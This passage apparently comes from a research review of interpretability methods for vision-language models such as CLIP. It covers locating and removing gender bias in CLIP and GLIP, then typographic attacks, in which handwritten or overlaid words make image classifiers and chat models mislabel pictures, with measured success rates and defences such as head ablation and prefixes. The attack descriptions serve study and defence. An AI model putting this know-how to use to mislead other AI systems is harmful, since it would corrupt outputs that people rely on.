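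3. Feed the model $x'$ but force the component to keep its old values $z(x)$. The change in the bias score is the direct effect, which does not pass through the component.
4. Feed the model the original $x$ but give the component the values $z(x')$. The change, $B(x, z(x)) - B(x, z(x'))$, is the indirect effect, which passes through the component.
5. Repeat this with more of the model's attention heads, from the first layer to the last.

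On the photograph collection MSCOCO, GLIP's bias score was 1.434. Masking the people reduced it by 32.57%, and using neutral words in the text reduced it by 15.48%. On a smaller collection, PASCAL-SENTENCE, the reductions were 12.98% and 5.64%. Changing only the attention heads of the image encoder reduced the bias by about 53% as much as masking did. Combining the image and text changes reduced the bias more than either did alone, but by less than the sum of the two reductions, so their effects overlap.

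Masking a person in an image requires no access to the weights, so anyone who can run GLIP could have learned that the image matters more than the text. The mediation analysis also measured how much of the effect passes through each encoder. Masking is a crude way to remove gender because it also removes clothing, posture and anything else inside the person's outline.

To reduce bias, Weng and colleagues added a face detector and a gender classifier to the image encoder, replaced each detected face with a prepared face of the other gender, and averaged the features of the two versions. For text, they averaged the features of the original and a version with the gender words swapped. They did not edit the attention heads they had examined, so the repair made little use of where they had located the bias.

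| Repair of GLIP | Bias on MSCOCO | Bias on PASCAL-SENTENCE | Detection precision on MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.434 | 0.763 | 46.6 |
| Averaging in the image encoder | 1.118 (−22.03%) | 0.694 (−9.04%) | 46.2 |
| Averaging in the text encoder | 1.322 (−7.81%) | 0.754 (−1.18%) | 46.6 |

The PASCAL-SENTENCE figures are weak evidence. Weng and colleagues also split the pictures of men into two random halves and computed the same score between them, and did the same for women. Gender cannot explain a difference within one gender, yet the scores were 0.341 and 0.381, about half of the supposed gender bias. Because the formula uses absolute values, random variation appears as bias. The equivalent scores for MSCOCO were 0.278 and 0.359, so the 1.434 there is well above what random variation produced.

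### Switching off attention heads in CLIP

An edit to named components needs a finer method of location. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, used the fact that the output of a vision transformer is a sum of contributions from its attention heads and other parts. Let $z^{l,h}$ be the contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$, $P$ the final projection and $t_y$ the embedding of the sentence for class $y$. The head's contribution in favour of $y$ over another class $\bar{y}$ is then

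$$V^{l,h} = \langle P(z^{l,h}), t_y \rangle - \langle P(z^{l,h}), t_{\bar{y}} \rangle$$

Locate-Then-Correct uses examples in which a misleading cue conflicts with the right class, such as a waterbird in front of a land background. For each picture, it finds the attention head that contributes most to the decision, then compares how often each head ranks first among CLIP's wrong answers and among its right ones. The method treats heads that rank first more often among the wrong answers as carriers of the misleading association, and heads that rank first more often among the right answers as carriers of the class.

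The correction has two parts. Ablation replaces the output of each misleading head with its average over the dataset, so that it no longer varies with the picture. "Knowledge injection" then strengthens the heads that carry the class. Yeo and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o for visual differences between the two classes, and took the difference $u$ between the embeddings of the two descriptions. They then updated each class head by

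$$z \leftarrow z + u\,\frac{\langle z,u \rangle}{\langle u,u \rangle}$$

This doubles the part of the head's output that points in the direction $u$ and leaves the rest alone.

For gender they used GenderBias-VL, a set of artificial images that shows workers of both genders in 177 occupations. OpenCLIP has to choose between two occupations, for example pilot and flight attendant. The fairness measure is the difference in accuracy between pictures of men and women, averaged over occupations. Yeo and colleagues located the heads with 25 occupations and tested on the other 152. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, for the ten occupations on which each unedited model was most biased:

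| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 74.0 | 54.7 | 67.7 |
| Projection of the text embedding only (Ortho-Cali) | 36.2 | 29.7 | 32.5 |
| Ablation, heads chosen by reading descriptions (TextSpan) | 42.2 | 42.7 | 57.8 |
| Ablation, heads chosen by score | 43.9 | 43.7 | 59.5 |
| Knowledge injection, heads chosen by score | 18.2 | 24.8 | 30.3 |
| Ablation and injection, heads chosen by score | 10.0 | 18.0 | 27.4 |
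| Ablation and injection, random heads | 30.5 | 35.3 | 33.4 |

The full method had the smallest gaps at all three sizes. But ablation, the step that removes the suspected bias, did worse than Ortho-Cali, a method that requires knowing the attribute at fault but not its location in the model. Most of the gain came from strengthening the heads that help CLIP recognise the occupation.

Editing random heads also narrowed the gap on the ten occupations by more than half in the smallest model, which makes the table harder to interpret. This is probably because the unedited model did worst on those ten, so almost any disturbance will tend to bring them back towards the average. Over all the occupations, random edits changed the gap from 16.3 to 12.2 points in the smallest model, from 12.9 to 14.6 in the middle one and from 15.2 to 15.0 in the largest. The full method reduced it to 9.4, 9.8 and 10.1,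 so the choice of heads mattered.

These results are gaps between genders, which can also shrink if the model gets worse for everyone. Waterbirds, where the bias concerns backgrounds rather than people, provides better evidence on accuracy. With the full method, average accuracy rose at every model size. In ViT-L/14, it rose from 72.3% to 84.1%, and accuracy on the worst group rose from 44.5% to 74.6%. With random heads, accuracy on the worst group fell to 15.2%.

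The comparison with TextSpan helps show whether an auditor can work from descriptions. TextSpan, which Gandelsman and colleagues developed, lists the sentences that best match each head's output, and a person reads them and decides which heads to switch off. Choosing heads this way gives gaps within two points of those from the score. On FairFace, the two methods gave identical skews for two model sizes (16.8 and 26.2, in hundredths of MaxSkew). In this case, reading descriptions led to a repair about as good as the automatic one, although it took more work and two readers might disagree. The descriptions were in words, however, so the result doesn't show whether pictures of a head would have worked as well.

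### Removing sparse features

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to name components, and they may separate concepts that share a neuron. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one to rebuild CLIP's embeddings at several levels of detail at once, from very few active features to many. They named a feature after the word whose CLIP embedding lies closest to the feature's direction, then checked the name against the images and captions that activate the feature most. This gave valid names to 140 of several thousand features.

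To look for bias, Zaigrajew and colleagues trained a gender classifier on CLIP embeddings of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They then raised one feature at a time, converted the result back into an embedding and measured how the classifier's prediction changed. Raising "bearded" or "glasses" pushed it towards male, and raising "blonde" pushed it towards female. They used dataset examples for diagnosis and followed this with a causal check, but they computed no fairness score and did not try to correct any bias. A beard is also a fairly good clue to gender, so the result for "bearded" is weak evidence of prejudice.

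In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct social bias. They trained sparse autoencoders on faces or captions without demographic labels, then used labels to find what they call social neurons. A feature qualifies for a group if it is active on at least 90% of that group's examples and on less than 90% of every other group's. For each group, they took the qualifying feature with the highest average activation, so nobody had to interpret a feature from its examples.

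To remove the bias, they set the chosen features to zero and rebuilt the embedding $\hat{v}$ from the remaining ones. Because a rebuilt embedding may drift towards the autoencoder's training data, they mixed it with the original embedding $v$:

$$v' = \alpha \hat{v} + (1-\alpha)v$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Their results on FairFace, for gender skew in CLIP ViT-B/16, include Berg and colleagues' prefix and two other methods that do not identify internal components. Bend-VLM adjusts the embedding separately for each query, and SANER trains an added layer to erase gender from texts that do not mention it. The figures are MaxSkew@1000 multiplied by 100:

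| Method | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21.9 | 33.5 | 19.8 | 32.5 |
| Learned prompt prefix | 11.9 | 29.8 | 19.3 | 28.7 |
| Bend-VLM | 10.8 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 9.1 |
| SANER | 8.9 | 14.5 | 7.7 | not given |
| Sparse features, image encoder | 14.2 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
| Sparse features, text encoder | 7.1 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 8.1 |
| Sparse features, both encoders | 11.1 | 19.4 | 18.0 | 10.3 |

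The prefix that Berg and colleagues trained on adjectives helps with adjectives but barely helps with other kinds of query. An and colleagues' method, which removes sparse features from the text encoder, works more widely. But Bend-VLM does better than their method on occupations and activities and nearly as well on stereotypes, and SANER does better on two of the three kinds of query for which it has a result. Knowing where the bias is in the model therefore gave them a repair whose steps a person can inspect, but not the strongest repair.

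The best place to edit also changed with the model. In a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14 at higher resolution, editing the image encoder worked better, while editing the text encoder increased the skew for activities from 23.2 to 26.9. Auditors would therefore have to locate the bias again for each model. An and colleagues also applied their method to InternVL2, which answers questions about images, and report that the share of questions on which its rate of "yes" answers differed between men and women fell by 40–50%. They state that both kinds of model kept their general performance.

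In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) got a much worse result from the usual way of switching off sparse features, which left CLIP more biased than before. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on about 37 million varied images, set the features that a linear probe relied on most to predict gender to zero, and rebuilt the embeddings. On hair-colour queries in CelebA, MaxSkew rose from 0.294 to 0.574, with large variation between runs.

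They then chose the features whose activations differ most between pictures of men and women, measured by the distance between the two distributions. Setting these to zero lowered MaxSkew to 0.263. But for the worst-off combination of gender and hair colour, the classifier's ROC-AUC fell from 0.755 to 0.528. ROC-AUC is the chance that the model ranks a picture with the right hair colour above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. A model that ranks faces almost at random will also retrieve men and women more evenly, so a fairness score alone could make this look like a success.

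Bărbălau and colleagues proposed a gentler edit. They combine the encoder weights of the selected features into a single gender direction $d$ and subtract from each embedding only the part along it:

$$x \leftarrow x - d\,\frac{\langle x,d \rangle}{\langle d,d \rangle}$$

A further adjustment, which blends encoder weights before the subtraction, kept the worst group's ROC-AUC at 0.752 but reduced MaxSkew only to 0.261. Bend-VLM, which uses no autoencoder, reduced MaxSkew to 0.180 on its own, and the two methods together reduced it to 0.115. In this test, the internal edit was most useful as a supplement to Bend-VLM.

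### Repairing a generator while it trains

All the edits so far leave the trained weights unchanged. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2025), in *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair*, changed the weights during training. Although their title refers to multimodal learning, their image model is a network that generates faces for a requested class. They also trained a classifier for toxic text.

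The method builds an attribution graph with a node for each channel of the generator and an edge wherever changing one channel strongly affects the importance of a channel in the next layer. It selects channels whose importance correlates with a manually specified description of demographic bias. It then shifts parts of the generator's random input and measures the average effect on a concept in the generated images. If the effect exceeds a threshold, training shrinks the weights that feed the selected channels.

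The main reported result is a 41% reduction in the difference between demographic groups, from 0.070 to 0.041. The paper's text describes 0.070 as the score of an unregularised model, but in the results it belongs to a generator already trained with a penalty for bias. The same generator without that penalty scored 0.097. Image quality also improved. FID, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, fell from 15.9 to 12.7. The toxicity classifier's accuracy was 94.1% with the repair and 93.2% without it.

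Mohammad and Bayazıt report that the group difference was 22% larger when they selected channels by correlation alone, which supports checking which channels cause the bias before trying to correct it. But none of their ablations applies the same penalty to randomly chosen channels. Their fairness formula also subtracts one group's average generated output from another's, and they do not explain how they turn a difference between images into a single number. The 41% reduction is therefore hard to compare with the reductions in CLIP.

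### Whether a bias survives the loss of one component

If many units each carry a small part of a bias, removing one should leave most of the bias in place. The remaining units may also duplicate the removed unit's information, so removing it would have little effect.

The clearest evidence for gender comes from CLIP-clip, a baseline in Berg and colleagues' study. It deletes a chosen number of the entries in CLIP's embeddings that carry the most information about gender. A first cut lowered MaxSkew by 48% and ImageNet accuracy by 1%. Deleting more entries lowered MaxSkew by 69% in total and accuracy by 5%, and deleting still more lowered them by 76% and 18%. The last reduction in skew therefore lost far more accuracy than the earlier ones. Berg and colleagues' explanation is that no single entry is devoted to gender, so each deletion also removes other information.

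In the larger CLIP model, An and colleagues also tested a method that picks out gender-specific neurons in the encoder's own layers. It lowered the skew for occupations from 31.5 to 23.5 but raised the skew for activities from 23.2 to 26.0. Removing sparse features from the image encoder instead lowered the two skews to 20.4 and 17.2. This fits the idea that the original neurons mix gender with other concepts and that an autoencoder partly separates these concepts. An and colleagues also cite earlier work in which pruning the weights most closely tied to bias seriously damaged a model's general ability.

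Some results suggest instead that bias is concentrated. An and colleagues reduced the skew for stereotypes from 32.5 to 8.1 with only one sparse feature per gender in the text encoder. They also partly replaced the embedding with a rebuilt one, which may account for some of the reduction. In SteerViT, Azizi and colleagues needed to switch off only one layer, but a layer is a much larger target than a neuron.

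Yeo and colleagues scored the heads of ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds and identified just one as carrying the link between background and bird. Ablating it reduced the gap between average and worst-group accuracy from 27.8 to 23.2 points, so most of the gap remained. Either the score missed other components that carry the link, or the rest of the model can make the same mistake without that head.

Even an edit to the right component may remove something the model needs. On Waterbirds, Yeo and colleagues could distinguish heads that recognise the background from heads that link it to a kind of bird, so they could weaken the link and mostly preserve the recognition. For gender, the two sets of heads were the same, so switching them off would probably also impair legitimate queries, such as a search for photographs of female surgeons.

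A repair can also shift bias to another group, as Hamidieh and colleagues' comparison of CLIP models suggests. Bărbălau and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether reducing one bias amplifies another. The prompt prefix, by contrast, was trained against gender skew alone but also lowered racial skew on FairFace by 40%.

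## Written words that fool CLIP

In their article on CLIP's neurons, Goh and colleagues also describe typographic attacks, which require only pen and paper. Of the 2021 findings, this weakness is the best evidence that looking at units can reveal faults before deployment.

### Who noticed the weakness

The article presents the attack as an idea that came from studying the neurons, which react so strongly to text that the researchers wondered whether handwriting alone could fool the model. The credits at the end suggest a different order of events. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first observed that it was learning to read. Once the team knew that CLIP used text to classify images, he proposed typographic attacks as a research direction. Chelsea Voss then ran the experiments and confirmed that the attacks worked both with linear probes and zero-shot. She also found attacks "in the wild",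 OpenAI's phrase for photographs of handwritten words. She studied how the neurons respond to pictures of dictionary words only after this work.

The credits do not record how Radford noticed that CLIP could read. He gave weekly advice to Gabriel Goh, who discovered the multimodal neurons, so the neurons may have played a part. But the credits list no visualisation work by Radford, and the ability to read also shows in a model's outputs. Park, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, found that this ability appears abruptly after long training, while a model's understanding of what a picture shows grows gradually from early on. A developer who tests a model regularly during training could notice such a jump without examining its units.

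### How a word can stand in for an object

OpenAI attributes these errors to neurons that respond both to a thing and to its written name. Its example is neuron 1330, the finance neuron, which responds to images of piggy banks and to the string "$$$". When dollar signs on a picture of a dog activate this neuron, CLIP classifies the dog as a piggy bank.

A linear probe shows why this can happen. Let $a_k(x)$ be the activation of unit $k$ on the picture $x$, and $w_{c,k}$ the weight that the probe gives this unit for class $c$. Apart from a constant, the score of the class is

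$$s_c(x) = \sum_k w_{c,k}\,a_k(x)$$

Suppose the probe rightly puts the picture in class $d$ (dog), and added text changes each activation by $\Delta a_k$. The piggy bank class $c$ then overtakes the dog class when

$$\sum_k (w_{c,k} - w_{d,k})\,\Delta a_k > s_d(x) - s_c(x)$$

The right-hand side is the dog class's lead before the attack. One unit can overcome that lead if the text activates the unit strongly and the probe gives it a large weight for piggy banks. The units that respond to the dog need not change. In zero-shot use the reasoning is roughly the same, except that the weights come from the sentence for each class.

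A few units can carry much of the evidence for a class. Goh and colleagues fitted a sparse probe that used an average of three neurons per ImageNet class, and the right class was among its top five guesses for 56.4% of the pictures. However, they report no experiment in which they switched off the finance neuron and checked whether the dollar signs lost their effect. *Dyslexify* (2025) later provided causal evidence for larger components, tracing the written-word information to attention heads in the second half of CLIP's layers.

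It is less clear how much such units respond to a word's meaning and how much to its letters. "Meow" looks nothing like a cat, so a neuron that responds to both must have learned something about meaning. But Goh and colleagues also found a neuron that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which share little except their spelling. In *Textural or Textual*, Wang and Ma (2025) compared synonyms with pairs of words that look alike but differ in meaning. They found that the models clearly separate words by meaning only in the final block of layers, and that most of the improvement in the later layers comes from telling spellings apart. This is compatible with the 2021 findings, because Goh and colleagues examined only a layer near the end of the image encoder. An auditor who examined earlier layers might find mostly responses to the shapes of letters.

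The resulting errors resemble the Stroop effect, in which people take longer to name the colour of a word's ink if the word names a different colour. Goh and colleagues had CLIP classify such words by ink colour. CLIP, which cannot take more time over a harder picture, made errors at a very high rate.

### The attacks that OpenAI measured

The photographs of handwritten labels were a proof of concept and provided no success rate. To measure one, the researchers overlaid text at the same eight positions on 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set. An attack succeeded if CLIP's most likely class became the target class, and the researchers did not count images that CLIP had already put in that class. Before they added text, the RN50x4 version of CLIP classified 74.2% of the images correctly.

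| Target class | Added text | Pixels changed (%) | Success with linear probe (%) | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59 | 95.4 | Inspecting neurons |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33 | 62.2 | Search over class names |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44 | 46.5 | Inspecting neurons |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | 6.99 | 36.4 | Inspecting neurons |

Goh and colleagues report a best success rate of 97%, with about 7% of the pixels changed. They call this competitive with the adversarial patch, a sticker whose pattern an attacker optimises by computer until a network mistakes any scene for, say, a toaster. The comparison is loose because the patch results come from another model. But an attacker can write a word without a program or access to the network.

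The researchers deliberately looked for effective words, so these rates do not show how well an arbitrary word would work. Even among the words they found, success varied from about a third of the images to nearly all. Some pictures may also have been easy to attack. In one example, CLIP correctly chose "Chihuahua" before the attack, but with a probability of only 17.5%, barely ahead of another small breed. With "pizza" written on the picture, it gave the class pizza 83.7%.

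### Whether the neurons were needed

The researchers found their attack texts in two ways. They searched by hand for neurons that seemed sensitive to particular text, which produced the attacks for piggy bank, waste container and Siamese cat. They also ran a brute-force search over the ImageNet class names for short names that work as attacks by themselves, which produced rifle, pizza, radio, iPod, shark and library.

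Finding six of the nine texts therefore required only a list of classes and a way to run the classifier. An outsider without access to the weights could have discovered the weakness by the same search and measured it on the same images.

The neurons supplied texts that a search over class names would have missed. The neuron for waste containers (it also responds to necklaces) responds to "trash", "waste" and "garbage", and the one for piggy banks responds to "price" and "cheap". But an attacker who wanted a classifier to see a waste container would probably think of "trash" unaided, and a search over ordinary English words would presumably have found both "trash" and "meow". Testing 10,000 words on 1,000 images would take ten million classifications, a fortieth of the number of pictures in CLIP's training set. The dollar signs are the hardest of the three texts to guess, and they had the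 lowest success rate in the table. Goh and colleagues do not report what happens if one writes "piggy bank" or "waste container" in full, so it is unclear whether the texts from the neurons work better than the obvious ones.

Visualisation thus explained the weakness and suggested some of the words, but an auditor could have found the weakness without it.

### Newer CLIP-type models

OpenAI chose words for their effect on the model and added them to images by computer. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) used photographs of everyday objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The dataset has 1,162 images covering 660 kinds of object and 206 words. Each photograph also has a clean copy, with the writing painted over in the colour of the note, and a synthetic copy, with the same word in a computer font. The model had to choose between two labels, the object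 and the written word, so random guessing would be right half the time.

RN50x4, the model whose neurons Goh and colleagues had studied, correctly classified 98.19% of the clean photographs but only 32.90% of those with handwriting. In two cases out of three it labelled the photograph with the written word instead of the object, although nobody had picked the words to suit this model. The weakness found in 2021 was therefore not limited to a few well-chosen texts.

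Across 99 CLIP-type models, handwriting lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average and the computer font lowered it by 36. The drop varied widely between models, and OpenAI's were among the worst. Its ResNets averaged 35.76% accuracy on the handwritten notes and its vision transformers 43.63%. The SigLIP models that Google trained on its own WebLI data did much better but still lost between 10 and 18 points. Across all model types, model size made no noticeable difference, but larger notes lowered accuracy more.

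Westerhoff and colleagues attribute part of the variation to training data. They compared ten models with the same architecture, ViT-B/16, whose accuracy on the handwritten notes ranged from 68.39% to 91.82%. However, the models also differ in training length. According to their labels in OpenCLIP, the public library that distributes them, seven processed about a billion training examples and the other three roughly 13 billion or more. The seven with shorter training all scored above 71%, and the other three all scored below 70%.

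The full results include thirteen smaller models, trained on the smaller versions of two public datasets, whose accuracy changed by less than two points when the handwriting appeared. These models were also less accurate on the clean photographs, at 73% to 91%. If reading develops late in training, as Park and colleagues found, they may not have learned to read. Some apparent robustness would then reflect too little training and disappear as a model improved.

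One of the comparisons isolates the effect of the data. A model trained on CommonPool, a large collection of image-text pairs from the web, scored 88.72%. Another, trained for equally long on only the pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 rated most similar, scored 71.15%. A vulnerable model probably gives high ratings to pictures that contain the words of their own captions, so filtering by its ratings passes the weakness on to the next model.

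### Models that answer in text

According to *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), irrelevant text in a picture still distorts the output of the CLIP-type encoders inside many generative models. Westerhoff and colleagues gave about eleven of these models the same photographs and asked them to choose between the object and the word. The accuracy of LLaVA's 13-billion-parameter version fell from 98.88% to 58.00%, and that of its 34-billion-parameter version only to 84.85%. Both use the same OpenAI encoder, which scores 33.85% by itself, so a stronger language model seems to compensate for part of the encoder's weakness. Among the commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 91.13% and GPT-4o to 96.82%. Adding a warning about typographic attacks to the question made little difference.

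The image encoder does not fully determine how robust the complete model is. Westerhoff and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA with a different encoder, which lost 25 points to the handwriting when tested on its own, compared with 65 for OpenAI's. The new LLaVA was still no more robust than the original. An audit of the image encoder's neurons could therefore overstate or understate the complete model's weaknesses.

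In *Read or Ignore?*, Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) added one misleading word to images of ordinary scenes, at a random spot that covered no existing text. Each question offered four objects, and the word named one of the wrong ones. Their validation set has 3,166 images. The six open models they tested got 92% to 97% of the questions right without the word and 51% to 74% with it. Qwen3-VL, one of the newest, fell from 96.1% to 72.4%, and Llama-3.2-Vision fell from 95.5% to 59.2%. Words closer in meaning to the right answer misled the models more. Qwen3-VL got 76.8% right when the word came from a distant category and 66.2% when it came from the same category as the true object.

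*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested the role of meaning by changing only the area with the inserted text in 600 attacked pictures, then putting the same question to two open models. The models' average accuracy was 88.92% on the clean pictures and 57.08% on the attacked ones. Blurring the text, rotating it or changing its font, which left the meaning intact, raised accuracy only to 64.64%. Removing the text or replacing it with nonsense or a neutral word raised it to 86.57%. The gap between the two groups of changes is large, but two of the five changes in the second group left no text at all, so it does not measure the effect of meaning alone.

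Lu and colleagues also measured four undefended models on several existing collections of attacks. Besides the handwritten notes, they used SceneTAP, which fits the text into the scene, and a collection in which a vision-language model had written the misleading text for each picture. The table gives the percentage of right answers under attack:

| Model | Handwritten notes | Text fitted to the scene | Text written by a model |
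|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7 | 71.9 | 17.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9 | 72.3 | 11.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7 | 59.3 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1 | 86.8 | 54.8 |

Some of the errors in the last column may come from hard questions rather than from the attack. The 600 pictures came in equal parts from the three collections, so with an average of 88.92% on the clean versions, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision must have averaged at least 67% on the clean pictures from the hardest collection. The model-written text therefore lowered these two models' accuracy by about 50 points or more.

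GPT-4.1-mini looks almost immune to the handwritten notes, so an auditor who used only those would have passed it. The choice of attack therefore matters as much here as the choice of labels does in a test for prejudice. An auditor cannot make up for a poor choice by looking at the model's neurons, because OpenAI has not released its weights. The newest commercial models in these tests date from spring 2025, and their developers have since replaced them, so the figures do not show how the leading models of late 2026 respond to the same pictures.

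## Defending CLIP by suppressing its response to written words

Since 2022, several groups have tried to stop written words from overriding what a picture shows, without retraining CLIP from scratch. Their work is a good test of whether knowing a model's internal parts helps to repair it, because accuracy on pictures with misleading words is easy to measure and some competing methods use no internal knowledge. None of the methods starts from a feature visualisation, but one from 2026 uses dataset examples to find the parts of the model it targets.

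### A projection that removes spelling from the embeddings

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, first tested how closely CLIP associates a written word with the thing it names. Using only the image encoder, they matched ImageNet photographs to pictures of class names on a white background. The closest picture showed the right name for 10.58% of photographs, against about 0.1% for guessing. They also matched pictures of random letter strings to the same strings entered as text, and CLIP picked the right string out of 20,000 in 61.77% of cases. Those strings had probably never appeared in a photograph CLIP was trained on, so it must recognise letters to some extent separately from meaning.

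If the two abilities are separate, it may be possible to remove one and keep the other. Materzyńska and colleagues tried to do this by learning a matrix $W$ that multiplies CLIP's image and text embeddings. Each training example combined an ImageNet photograph, its class name, a random word or nonsense string, a picture of that string, and the photograph with the string added. Training pulled together pairs with the same visual content, such as the photograph with and without the added string, and pushed apart pairs that shared only the writing. A penalty on $\lVert I - WW^{T} \rVert$ kept $W$ close to orthogonal, so that it could discard some directions while hardly distorting the rest. Without the penalty, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 12.89%.

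The final matrix reduced the embedding from 512 dimensions to 256. It raised accuracy from 33.04% to 40.62% on photographs with an added word but lowered it from 56.72% to 50.37% on photographs without one, so the loss was nearly as large as the gain. The method works on the embedding as a whole and does not identify which units inside the encoder respond to writing.

To check the result, Materzyńska and colleagues used a method very close to feature visualisation. They optimised the input of an image generator until CLIP's embedding of the picture matched its embedding of a word. With the original CLIP, prompts such as "peas" and "police" produced pictures containing the word's letters. With the projection, the pictures still showed the subject but not the letters. An image generator can add content that does not come from CLIP, but the same generator made both sets of pictures, so the difference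 must come from the projection.

*Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023), by Azuma and Matsui, uses the same kind of check. Their method leaves both encoders unchanged and learns one artificial word to put before the class name in the text. Pictures optimised for "corn" or "flower" with this prefix still show the subject, but contain nonsense strings instead of the written word. In both studies, the researchers used the pictures to confirm a repair they had made by other means. Defense-Prefix became a standard baseline, and later papers commonly compare their methods with it. Its dataset of 1,000 attack photographs, RTA-100, became a standard test.

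### Where information about the word enters

In *Dyslexify*, Lorenz Hufe and colleagues looked for the parts of the image encoder that carry information about written words in five OpenCLIP vision transformers, from ViT-B to the much larger ViT-bigG. Besides the image patches, these models process an extra position called the class token. It collects information from the patches through the attention heads, and its final value becomes the image embedding.

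The team made a test set by writing the name of a wrong class at a random place on each picture in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They then trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the written word. Object accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer. Word accuracy stayed low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half and exceeded 99% at the last layer in every model. Both accuracies rose after attention layers and tended to drop after the layers between them, so the team searched for the source among the attention heads.

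A probe shows that information is present at some point in the model, but not that the model uses it. The team therefore needed a way to identify individual heads and intervene on them.

### A score for attention to text

They placed words at the bottom of 10,000 photographs that originally contained hardly any writing, so that they knew which patches held text. For head $i$ in layer $\ell$, let $A_{i,\ell,t}(x)$ be the weight that the head gives to patch $t$ of picture $x$ when it passes information to the class token. Let $m_t$ be 1 if the patch contains writing and 0 otherwise. The typographic attention score is

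$$T_{i,\ell} = \sum_{x \in D} \frac{\sum_{t} m_t\, A_{i,\ell,t}(x)}{\sum_{t} A_{i,\ell,t}(x)}$$

The fraction is the share of the head's attention to the picture that falls on the writing. Summing it over the photographs $D$ gives each head a score the team could use to rank them. Most heads scored about the same. A few in the second half of the layers scored more than two standard deviations above the average, and the word probe's accuracy began to climb only after those layers.

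The score measures where a head attends but not what it passes on. It also requires researchers to suspect text in advance, since somebody has to mark the patches that contain it. The team came closest to using dataset examples when they studied the top-ranked head in ViT-B. This head attended more to pictures with added words than to ordinary ones, but it also attended strongly to some ordinary ImageNet pictures. When the researchers looked at those pictures, they found watermarks and copyright tags.

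### Choosing which heads to switch off

Switching off every head with a high score might damage ordinary recognition, so Dyslexify adds heads to a list one at a time, in descending order of score. After each trial it measures accuracy on clean pictures and on pictures with misleading words. The rule is as follows:

1. If switching off the new head as well as those already on the list does not improve accuracy on the attacked pictures, skip it. After ten skips in a row, stop.
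2. If it does improve accuracy, compare clean accuracy with that of the original model. If the loss has reached the tolerance of 0.01 (one percentage point), stop without adding the head.
3. Otherwise add the head to the list and go on to the next.

As an invented example, suppose the original model gets 75.0% of the clean pictures right. With three heads switched off, it gets 74.6% of the clean pictures and 58.0% of the attacked ones right, and switching off a fourth head changes these figures to 74.5% and 60.5%. The fourth head joins the list because accuracy on attacked pictures rises by 2.5 points, where any gain is enough, and the total loss on clean pictures from the original model is 0.5 points, which is below the tolerance. If clean accuracy had fallen to 73.9%, the total loss of 1.1 points would have ended the search, even if a head further down the ranking would have improved accuracy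 on attacked pictures without lowering it on clean ones.

Ablating a head here means setting its contribution to the class token to zero, while leaving its contribution to the patch tokens and the model's weights unchanged. The table gives the number of heads the rule selected and the percentage accuracy on ImageNet-100. The blurred-text column is for a simpler defence, in which a text detector finds the writing and a program blurs it before the image goes into CLIP.

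| Model | Heads switched off | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, heads off | Attacked, text blurred | Change on clean pictures with heads off (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.94 | 66.84 | 68.52 | +0.64 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.90 | 72.22 | 75.12 | −0.24 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.08 | 75.34 | 79.98 | −0.34 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.70 | 68.76 | 79.56 | −0.66 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.90 | 78.64 | 80.84 | −0.34 |

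The team switched off at most 10.1% of a model's heads and gained up to 22.06 points on attacked pictures, while losing less than one point on clean ones. The defence also worked on photographs of notes that were not used in the selection, with all five models gaining between 11.9 and 16.6 points on RTA-100. Only ViT-L, in which the rule selected the largest share of heads, lost more than one point on other clean pictures. It lost 1.74 points on a collection of aircraft types and 1.17 on one of dishes, so meeting the tolerance on the selection data does not guarantee meeting it on other data.

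A further experiment supports the claim that these heads cause the error. Instead of switching them off, the team varied how each head split the class token's attention between the token itself and the picture. The more attention went to the picture, the more often CLIP labelled the image with the written word. Goh and colleagues did not collect this kind of causal evidence for the finance neuron.

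### Simpler repairs as a yardstick

Blurring did better than head ablation on attacked pictures at every model size, by almost 11 points in ViT-G, and changed clean accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Doing both never beat blurring alone, though it tied in ViT-H. *Dyslexify* reports this result in an appendix prompted by a reviewer's suggestion. It defends head ablation on the grounds that blurring takes extra computation for every picture, whereas the search for heads happens once per model, and that blurring doesn't explain why CLIP fails. The extra computation matters to someone who processes millions of images, but explaining the failure matters more to a researcher than to a developer who just wants a robust classifier. The comparison covers only computer-rendered words in three common fonts, and a text detector may miss more in photographs of handwriting.

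Dyslexify had mixed results against Defense-Prefix. On ViT-L, Dyslexify reached 71.00% on RTA-100, and the learned prefix reached 62.20%. On the sticky-note photographs that Materzyńska and colleagues had collected, the prefix reached 82.78% and Dyslexify 60.56%. That set has just 180 pictures, but a 22-point difference is too large to attribute to chance.

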